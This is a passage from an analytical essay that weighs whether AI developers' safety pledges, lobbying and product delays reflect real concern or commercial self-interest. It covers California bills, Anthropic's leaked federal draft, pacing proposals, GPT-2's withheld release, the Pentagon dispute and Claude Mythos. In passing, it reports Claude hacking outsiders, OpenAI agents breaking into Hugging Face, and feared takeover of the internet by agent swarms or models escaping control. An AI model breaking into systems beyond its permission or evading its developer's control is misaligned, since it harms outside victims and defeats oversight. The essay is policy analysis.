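A company can also choose which of its rules the law will enforce. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its scaling policy as voluntary. Calvin called the framework weaker and complained that it contained nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei again defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A careful lawyer would advise any company to do the same, so the arrangement reveals little about motive. But it leaves Anthropic's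 more ambitious promises outside the part of the law that punishes companies for not following their framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to what Anthropic says about those promises.

The good-faith exemption may be hard to apply. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic blamed a configuration error, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, in a letter to Congress that Calvin criticised. The company later withdrew the claim, and Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. To punish such a statement, an attorney general would have to show that it was unreasonable when Anthropic made it, and the company knows far more than the state about why its models behave as they do.

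Outside audits could help show whether developers keep their safety promises. On September 29, 2026, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors must check. The accord sets no legal penalty for missing either date, though a developer that falsely announced it had passed an audit could be liable under California's law.

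## Lobbying and proposed laws

The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord also try to influence the laws that would bind them. When a developer warns of catastrophe and then offers to help write the rules, many people suspect that it wants rules that hurt its competitors. Economists had a theory about this long before the AI industry existed.

### Baptists and bootleggers

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want the state to grant subsidies, fix prices, act against substitutes for its product or keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline into the American market since 1938. A few airlines each gained a great deal from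 this and lobbied for it, while each passenger lost a little and hardly noticed, so regulatory capture can happen without bribery.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked as an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians an argument to repeat in public. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it left them the only sellers in town, and they quietly profited from it.

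The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this comparison to AI in a June 2023 essay. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from barriers to entry as the bootleggers. These categories are hard to apply to a company like Anthropic, where the same person could be both. They also don't settle whether a rule is good, since Sunday closing laws may have been wise or foolish regardless of who made money from them.

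### What a rule costs the company that supports it

A company that supports regulation only to gain an advantage has no reason to support a law that would hurt it more than its competitors. When a company does support such a law, outsiders can treat that as some evidence that its concern is sincere. Support for a law that would hurt competitors more doesn't help them judge its motives, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both support it.

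Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | The same, if the law exempts developers below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the exemption, the start-up pays a share of its revenue 200 times as large as the $10 billion company does, so the large company might support the law just to eliminate a competitor. With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing, and the large company accepts a small disadvantage by supporting the law. The cost relative to revenue is then highest for developers just above the exemption threshold.

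The answer also depends on what would happen without the proposed rule. Suppose there is a 60% chance that state laws will soon cost a developer $20 million a year, an expected cost of $12 million. A federal law that overrides the states and costs the developer $5 million a year would save it $7 million a year on average. The developer could truthfully say it had asked for a rule that costs it money, even though it expected to save money overall.

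### Licences, Europe and California

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. He asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects, but the exemption would have protected small companies only while their models remained well behind the leading ones. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, so a licensing requirement would have burdened it less than a competitor that still needed permission to build a comparable model.

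OpenAI was less keen on a law that was close to passing, the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark, found it telling that the threat came from a signatory of the extinction statement.

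Someone who sincerely feared catastrophe could take both positions, because the licence was meant to prevent catastrophe and the Act mostly covered matters such as hiring and credit. Sincere fear is harder to reconcile with what Altman told another Senate committee in May 2025, that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Congress had never acted on his licensing proposal, so he gave up nothing by making it or abandoning it.

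AI companies have had two chances to take a position on a California bill about catastrophic risk. The first, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have needed written safety plans and a way to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the second bill, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

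| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Did not endorse it |

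Both bills exempted small developers. Most large developers fought SB 1047, as companies that dislike regulation would. If they had wanted safety laws in order to drive out small developers, they would probably still have preferred these bills to nothing.

Anthropic is the exception, but supporting SB 53 required little of it, because it already published a framework of the kind the law requires, as did its main rivals. In Anthropic's favour, a fixed cost would have been about 60 times as large for it as for Google's parent company, relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5.5 billion a year when it endorsed the bill, while Google's parent had taken in about $350 billion in 2024. SB 1047 would have demanded more of Anthropic, which first bargained to stop the state from suing before any harm had occurred. That request may have been good policy, but it also reduced the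 bill's burden on Anthropic.

### Sacks's charge and the election money

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei pointed to the exemption in SB 53 and answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. His point about customers is convincing for start-ups that build products on Claude, but less so for those that train competing models.

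Trent makes a better case than Sacks did. He argues that thresholds, audits and reporting deadlines all favour companies with many lawyers, and that the cost of a $100 million training run could ruin a start-up, while Anthropic would barely notice it. But a start-up that can't afford the run will not cross a threshold set at that level. Even a rich newcomer can escape the heavier duties of SB 53, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, but it has nothing to sell, so its revenue is presumably far below that.

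The charge of self-interest fits Anthropic's position on computer chips much better than its position on state laws. The company has long pressed for strict limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Such limits hold back its Chinese competitors and do little direct harm to Anthropic. Trent reports that Anthropic even left a large technology trade group because the group wasn't hawkish enough on the subject. Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian governments must not get powerful AI first. He may well believe this, but outsiders can't tell from his support for chip controls.

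Companies and their executives have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It soon targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

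This spending is hard to reconcile with the theory that safety laws protect the leading developers. If they did, Brockman and Meta would be funding the other side. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so its opposition is what we would expect if Sacks's account were right. Anthropic backed its position with $20 million, but by November it was taking in that much about every three hours. According to Trent, it also spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but a company would do that whether it wanted strict rules or convenient ones.

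### A call to slow down

In a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their employers responded in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The essay appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and six weeks before Anthropic's prospectus.

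Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

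Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally and has begun. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to stop training models. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 would have been useless, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. But he thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

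The essay also says that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is right, Anthropic gave up little by calling for coordinated pacing, so the call is weak evidence of its motives. Its commitment on evaluators was the only one that did not depend on anyone else acting.

His rivals agreed quickly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Trent says Hassabis did too. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, took this as a sign that the idea was gaining support. It may have been, but none of the men who agreed had to slow down first, and those who were behind also had a selfish reason to welcome a slowdown proposed by the leading company.

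Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares and was reportedly telling investors about a $30 trillion market. His main objection would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere, because Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Trent called the second step "a cartel with a chaplain", which is close to Yandle's theory, with the same company acting as both Baptist and bootlegger. Competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need the government's help. Trent accepts that agent swarms and recursive improvement are real problems, but he objects to who would write the remedy.

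### The leaked bill

A month later, on October 16, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, which let outsiders compare the essay with what the company was asking for in private. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and said it represented proposals it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

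Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

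*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Can certify themselves |
| **State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act** | Overridden | Overridden |
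| **State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk** | Not specifically barred | Barred |
| **Company security, loss of containment, automated AI research** | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Safety advocates objected most to the procedure for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than existing law does.

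The word "imminent" adds to the difficulty. A judge could reasonably decide that a model's 2% chance of killing a million people is not imminent, even though the expected toll is 20,000, far above 50. Many of the catastrophes Anthropic warns about also combine a low probability with a very high death toll.

Another lawyer, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. This is odd, given Anthropic's complaints about slow politics. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

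Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said the company would rewrite the language on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended a meaningful burden of proof for halting a model, because that power is open to abuse, but agreed that the burden must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. He also said the bill left out the ideas in the pacing essay because they were too new for the company to have turned them into legislation.

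That last explanation is reasonable for speed limits, but it doesn't cover the licensing of evaluators, which the FRONTIER Act already contained. Mowshowitz replied that Cimino's comparison with workplace safety was wrong, because workplace dangers are ordinary and a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down before arguing about it.

The draft is poor evidence for the kind of regulatory capture Stigler saw in the airline industry, because light audits and a high threshold for blocking would have suited OpenAI or a new competitor as well as Anthropic. The draft looks worse when compared with the likely alternatives. Stronger state laws were on the way and a stronger federal bill was before Congress, so Anthropic was proposing lighter requirements than it might otherwise have faced.

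Fear of the government may explain this as well as fear of expense does. Hashim describes a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. Mowshowitz says the government had already stopped one of the company's models, Fable 5, in an improvised way that did lasting damage. Someone who believed in catastrophic risk could still dread giving that administration the power to shut models down. But the draft would also have bound later administrations and taken the power away from the states.

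### What changed in November

On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out a new position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. His position on state laws had changed a lot since the October draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

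A law like this would burden Anthropic more than its own draft would. The company may have corrected a badly written bill, as Cimino suggested, or given way to public anger. Either way, an essay commits it to little, and the next draft it gives Congress will be better evidence of its motives.

The speed limit is a good case for the cost test because it burdens developers by delaying them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Suppose a leading developer takes six months to produce each generation of models, its rival takes eight, and the wait adds two months to both.

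| Rule | Leader's generations in two years | Rival's generations in two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two-month wait | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| At most one generation every ten months | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The same wait slows the faster company more, because it interrupts that company more often. Either rule would therefore reduce a leader's speed advantage, although under the ten-month cap the leader would keep whatever head start it had on the first day. If Anthropic is the fastest, its support for such a law is decent evidence of concern, and stronger evidence than its support for SB 53. The calculation leaves out what a leader gains from a legal limit, such as protection from being overtaken by a more reckless rival. A badly written limit with expensive approvals could also keep newcomers out, as Trent fears.

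People who worry most about AI complained that Amodei asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that developers should pause as soon as possible, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore a deal with China. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. These critics dispute whether Amodei's plan would work, and they could be right even if he is sincere.

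### Whom a compute threshold binds

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all used training compute to identify models dangerous enough to regulate, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year fell below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the remark that many used "considerably less" and notes that an Anthropic employee said the count includes the later stages of training.

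Anthropic is probably subject to SB 53. The law covers any developer that trains even one model above the compute threshold, and a commenter answering backslashN observed that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above it. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a report before release, apply only to models above the threshold. If Anthropic trained a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and a less efficient rival needed 2 × 10²⁶ to match it, the two models would be equally dangerous, but only the rival would have to publish the report.

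The threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that took 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations would take 0.9 × 10²⁶ a year later and 10²⁵ two years after that. The threshold would then apply to companies that pursue the very largest models or waste computing, while capable models from laboratories that spend less would fall below it.

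This makes Anthropic's past support for such laws a little less impressive, since they may bind its rivals' models more often than its own. Nobody outside the company knows whether it foresaw this. Kaplan did write that public estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high. That counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to exploit the error would have left it uncorrected.

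Other measures would favour other companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives further training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response and called the measure an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model learns later, when developers train it to solve problems and write code. A company that made most of its progress in that later training could continue developing its models under a limit that stopped its competitors.

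### Future dangers and present rules

Another group of critics thinks that talk of catastrophe helps companies by keeping other laws off the agenda. Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead point to a much larger future danger, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to help.

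His evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In early 2023, before the open letters appeared, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

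Calo had made a similar argument in 2023, although he thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere. He argued that fixing biased or error-prone systems takes money and staff, whereas "mitigating the risk of extinction" might require only some vague white papers and a few workshops. Attention and money are limited, he wrote, so time spent on the distant danger leaves less for existing problems.

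The timing is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and gave officials a new reason to think about powerful AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March 2023 letter asking for a moratorium, so their not pausing doesn't show hypocrisy, though it raises the question for Musk, who did sign. The AI Act passed in 2024 with its rules on hiring and credit intact and new rules for the largest models. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of the rules on high-risk uses, it cited competitiveness and simpler compliance. Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms, but the experiments did not study officials.

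The companies' lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the theory that they talk about extinction to replace expensive rules with harmless ones. If that were their aim, they should have welcomed laws about extinction, or at least tolerated them, but most of them fought SB 1047. A defender of the theory can answer that the companies wanted to avoid binding rules of any kind, and that voluntary pledges were the harmless substitute. That version fits OpenAI fairly well in 2023, when it praised licences in Washington while seeking amendments in Brussels.

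It fits Anthropic's leaked draft badly. The draft would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk, the subject the company talks about most, and it explicitly left states free to protect children and whistleblowers.

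## Occasions when caution cost a company money

A developer can support safety bills for years without paying anything, because most bills never become law. Delaying a product or turning away a customer costs money at once, so outsiders can learn more from such decisions. Four questions apply to each of them:

- What did the company give up?
- Who bore the loss?
- What did the company get back?
- Would a company without the concern have done the same?

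Outsiders can best judge the motives behind a decision by the loss and gain that the leaders expected when they made it. Both can look very different a few years later.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, all harms well short of catastrophe. It first published a version 8% of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

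OpenAI gave up almost no money by withholding GPT-2, because it was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell and would otherwise have given the model away. The loss fell mainly on outside researchers. Vanya Cohen, who recreated GPT-2 soon after finishing a master's degree, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI* that the public would be safer if it knew these models well, just as doctored photographs lost much of their power once everyone had heard of Photoshop.

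In return, OpenAI got a lot of attention. It had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets, and *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reported the complaint that journalists had seen the large model but researchers had not. The announcement ended with a note that OpenAI was hiring. A month later the company set up its for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. *OpenAI Under Fire* reports the charge that withholding the code made GPT-2 seem more dramatic than it was. Nobody has shown that the publicity led to Microsoft's investment, which may have had more to do with the quality of the research.

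There is also evidence that the concern was real. Sutskever had argued privately for less openness in 2016, three years before OpenAI had a model to advertise, and the company's 2018 charter predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The journalist Karen Hao told Big Think that employees who feared AI might kill everyone led the effort to withhold GPT-2. Colleagues who did not share the fear resented being criticized for a decision they disagreed with. A publicity stunt would probably have caused less conflict inside the company.

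A company interested only in headlines might still have done the same, since the decision cost so little. But OpenAI gave the model away after nine months, when a company interested only in revenue would probably have kept it and charged for it. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two other laboratories had adopted staged releases. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model, reported that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That doesn't settle whether the delay was sensible, because even a sensible precaution against an uncertain danger will often turn out to have been unnecessary.

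In March 2025 OpenAI distanced itself from the decision, describing GPT-2 as a case of treating a weak system with too much caution because its staff had expected very powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, said none of the caution depended on that assumption. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Brundage was defending his own work, but he also had first-hand knowledge of the decision. Three of the seven people who signed the 2019 announcement had left to found Anthropic by 2025, so the caution of 2019 is better evidence about those three than about OpenAI in 2025.

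### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not put it on sale until the following March, and OpenAI won the customers. Dario Amodei has said several times that Anthropic waited because an early release could have started a race and left too little time to build such systems safely. In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) he compared the choice to the game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

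Amodei told an Indian podcast in February 2026 that delaying Claude's release was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported. He thought the delay had gained the world a few months. The founders and their investors bore the loss, as did anyone who would have liked to use Claude sooner.

The cost looked much lower in 2022, when nobody knew that chatbots would sell. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect its success. Suppose Anthropic's leaders saw a 5% chance that an early chatbot would be worth $10 billion to them and a 95% chance that it would be worth nothing. Their expected loss from forgoing it would have been $500 million, a serious sacrifice for a small company but a twentieth of the $10 billion it would seem to be in hindsight.

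Anthropic's wish to avoid starting a race also explains only part of its delay in releasing Claude. The race had begun once ChatGPT was out, but Anthropic still took more than three months to open Claude to the public. It may have needed the time for testing or for building a product. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled that a limited release came roughly two months after the collapse of FTX, Anthropic's largest investor, and a month before an investment by Google. Anthropic therefore had a financial reason to stop waiting, but that isn't evidence against its earlier reason for waiting.

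Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot is moderate evidence that the company was concerned about catastrophic risk. A less worried company could also have waited. Google had capable chatbots at the time and kept them from the public, partly to protect its reputation. But Anthropic had far less reputation to protect and needed money more.

Anthropic later benefited from the delay. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the host suggested that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing. Amodei replied that the delay had "real commercial consequences" but "set the culture of the company". He also cited Anthropic's research into why AI models behave as they do, based on looking inside them, which he said had no commercial value for about four years. Both examples are good answers to the cynic, but they also help Anthropic recruit,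 which offsets some of the delay's cost.

### The quarrel over the CSET report

The most favorable assessment of the delay came in October 2023, when Georgetown's CSET contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI in its report on costly signals. OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the risks of GPT-4, but the hurried competition that followed ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released something similar, and had accepted the lost revenue. CSET concluded that Anthropic wanted to promote industry norms, not to win back the losses through a larger market share. CSET had little evidence of this motive except Anthropic's own explanation and the delay itself.

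One of the co-authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Altman complained to her that the report could damage OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's claim that Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified about his conduct at the 2026 trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had misled a fellow director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Both women voted to dismiss him and so have a reason to defend that decision, but their accounts agree.

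Altman had a fair point that a director who publicly praises a competitor puts her company in an awkward position. His reaction also shows how much a reputation for caution was worth by 2023. He probably fought over a few pages in an academic report because he thought officials might read them and treat OpenAI worse.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it offered Amodei the job of chief executive and proposed a merger with Anthropic. He declined both. Dubach argues that Amodei could not have made a greater sacrifice to show that he meant what he said about safety. It is doubtful that he gave up so much, because most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave and he would have had to abandon or dilute his own company. It is also unclear whether a sincere person would have declined, since someone who most feared a careless OpenAI might have taken the chance to run it.

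### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most military uses but kept two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei refused to drop them on February 26, 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

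Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of what it was then earning. The label was a much bigger danger, because it could stop military suppliers from using Claude in their defence work and scare off other customers. Anthropic's executives told a court that the label might cost the company from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars in 2026. They had a reason to give large figures because they were asking the court for help, but officials had threatened to apply the label before Amodei refused, so he knew the danger was real.

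Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, which relied on a different law. The litigation was still going on in July. By then, as Chatham House notes, a national security directive had required agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limited how the government used its technology, so Anthropic stood to lose even more money by keeping its position.

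The refusal also won Anthropic support. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store within days, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the two limits. A critic could say that Anthropic gave up only a minor contract and got excellent advertising in return.

This would have made sense as advertising only if the company expected to gain enough subscribers to cover its losses. Suppose its leaders expected to lose $100 million from the contract and saw a 50% chance that the label would cost another $2 billion, for an expected loss of $1.1 billion. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so the company would have needed about 4.6 million extra subscribers for a full year, even if serving them cost nothing, and few executives would have counted on that many.

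The calculation leaves out the risk of losing staff. Many of Anthropic's researchers had joined because of its principles, and some might have resigned if it had given in. Even a company with no principles of its own could have refused just to keep employees like these.

Competitors reached agreements with the Pentagon, although their choices are hard to compare directly with Anthropic's. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and Altman said it contained the same two limits. Critics answered that OpenAI had accepted the government's reading of what was lawful. CSET's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) links to coverage of Pentagon agreements with seven large technology companies, so most firms in Anthropic's position evidently found terms they could accept.

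This refusal is the best public evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a large loss for a stated belief. It has less to do with catastrophic risk. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to be trusted with them, and he objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds. Someone who dismisses the risk of human extinction could hold both views.

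### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* notes that company documents called Mythos the most capable model Anthropic had developed. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers could do great damage with such a tool.

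Anthropic instead offered the model to a selected group, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their systems before other developers built an equally powerful model. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, several security firms and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. About forty other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that protect open-source software.

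Outsiders could check some of the claims. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Mozilla said the model had helped it find and fix 271 flaws for a single new version of its Firefox browser.

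Researchers at AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, showed much smaller, freely available models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, and those models spotted the flaws too. This test made the task easier, because finding the right piece among millions of lines is a large part of the work. Still, the result suggests that Mythos was less far ahead of other models than the announcement implied. On balance, Anthropic seems to have described a real and unusual ability, but perhaps exaggerated how unusual it was.

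#### Fear as marketing

Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the industry, accused the companies of repeating the same tactic of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. Other critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to raise its value before selling shares.

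Two of the people running Anthropic when it withheld Mythos in 2026 had been involved in OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 seven years earlier. As *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out, Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the public case for withholding it. They knew from experience that a model withheld as too dangerous gets far more coverage than an ordinary one. So they must have expected publicity from Mythos, which makes their decision weaker evidence of concern than the same decision would have been in 2019.

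But a company can expect publicity without acting for its sake. Outside tests also count against the simplest version of the charge, because they showed that the model could do most of what the company claimed, and a company that only wanted to frighten people would not have needed such a model. Altman was hardly neutral. In the same month, OpenAI offered a cybersecurity version of its own model only to defenders it had vetted.

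#### A shortage of chips

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone. A few weeks earlier, it had tightened limits on how much existing customers could use Claude at busy times. It also set Mythos's price at five times that of its previous best model, which suggests that Mythos was expensive to run.

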